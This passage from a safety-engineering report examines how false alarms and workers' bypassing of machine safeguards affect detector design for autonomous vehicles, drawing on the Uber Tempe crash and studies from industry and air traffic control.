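Uber's engineers feared false alarms, so they added the one-second braking delay described earlier, weakening the check before any operator could become frustrated with it. According to the NTSB's 2019 report on the Tempe crash, the software was meant to use that second to check the hazard and look for another path, or the safety driver was meant to take over.

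After the delay, the car would brake hard if it could still avoid the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gently rather than brake hard to soften the impact. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for the driver to do anything useful.

Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking active. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own system, but the results suggest that an independent check could have compensated for much of the weakness in Uber's software.

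After the crash, Uber removed the delay, which had used up most of the time remaining before impact. It also let the car brake hard even when braking could not prevent a collision, and moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's system could stay on. When Uber ran the updated software on data from the crash, the software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, which allowed it to begin braking more than four seconds before that time.

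The NTSB attributed the safety driver's inattention to a different cause, automation complacency, in which people stop monitoring a system because it usually works. Reducing false alarms would not fix this and might make it worse.

### Do false halts cause bypassing?

The experiments support one part of the claim, that people respond less when more alarms are false, but this doesn't necessarily mean that they miss more true alarms. In a field study, *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 alerts of possible conflicts between aircraft, 45% of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored more true ones or reacted more slowly. They often dealt with a conflict before the alert sounded. This may not apply to warehouse workers. Unlike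 controllers, who can see the traffic, they usually can't tell by looking whether an encoder has frozen.

Respondents to the machine surveys said that bypassing safeguards is common, but the surveys provide little evidence that false halts cause it. Respondents mainly described safeguards that slowed the work, and they reported other people's motives. Workers may also find it easier to tell an inspector about production pressure than about carelessness.

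DGUV also reports bypassed safeguards on 33% of machines in firms where managers tolerated bypassing, compared with 23% in firms where they did not. However, the same respondents reported both the bypassing and the managers' tolerance of it, and a manager is more likely to know about bypassing where it is common.

Even limited bypassing could cancel the benefit of a sensitive detector. Detector A catches 95% of failures when connected, but if workers disconnect it for 16% of operating time, it catches only about 80% (0.95 × 0.84), the same as detector B would if nobody disconnected it. Respondents estimated that 10% of machines have permanently bypassed safeguards, which is not far below 16%. An operator could test how the threshold affects bypassing by setting different thresholds on similar vehicles and recording how often staff disconnect each check.

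### Remedies

Given the reasons in the surveys, the most direct remedy is to let people do necessary work without bypassing safeguards. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) attributes many bypasses to machines that have no safe mode for setup or troubleshooting. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* suggests special operating modes and hold-to-run controls, which move the machine only while someone presses them.

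A safety officer at the German toolmaker Meissner told Apfeld and colleagues that bypassing occurred occasionally on enclosed milling machines without such modes. This is only one firm's experience, but it is consistent with the survey answers. The equivalent of such a mode for a halted warehouse vehicle would be a control that lets a worker move it out of the way at walking pace or slower.

Experimental evidence supports stating the reason for a halt, but also shows a drawback. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues asked students to find camouflaged soldiers in photographs with an automated aid in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003). After seeing the aid make mistakes, students distrusted even a reliable one unless they had learned why it might err. But the explanation also increased their trust when the aid did not deserve it. A message such as "lidar and wheel speed disagree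 by 0.6 m/s" is therefore safer than "lidar dirty", because it gives the check's measurement and does not encourage a technician to stop looking after wiping the window.

A quick authorised restart reduces the time that a bypass would save. If a bypass takes 12 minutes to set up and each halt lasts two minutes, the bypass saves time after six halts. If a restart takes 30 seconds, the bypass saves time only after 24 halts. With one false halt a shift, a worker would reach six halts within about a week, but at detector A's rate of one every 500 hours, it would take 3,000 hours. A faster restart should therefore discourage bypassing, but no trial described here has tested this. The restart still has to include the independent sensor check described earlier, or its speed will make it easier to ignore a fault.

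Logging bypasses would help people who don't know that a safeguard is off. Apfeld and colleagues found that about 5% of operators at the 202 machines didn't know about the bypass. In the newer survey, 72% of respondents favoured "intelligent safeguards", which include controls that detect bypassing, but this is their opinion about what would work.

The effect of logging bypasses probably depends on how managers use the log. The safety officer at one Audi plant said the company looked for the cause of a bypass instead of punishing it, while Meissner confiscated the tools and threatened repeat offenders with disciplinary action. The study did not compare the results. Punishment may deter some workers, but it also gives them a reason to hide bypasses from the log.

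Some laboratory evidence supports separating advisory alarms from automatic halts. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested alarms that indicated how likely a problem was. These alarms could help participants divide their attention between two tasks without necessarily adding to their mental load. An enforcement layer could similarly show a message before the slow-down and halt described earlier.

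People may learn to ignore advisory alarms, so a vehicle should not rely on a person responding to one when someone could be hurt within seconds. Separate alarm levels also do not prevent spoofing from causing false halts. Terrain warning systems, for example, already distinguish a caution from a "pull up" warning, but a large enough position error can trigger the stronger one.
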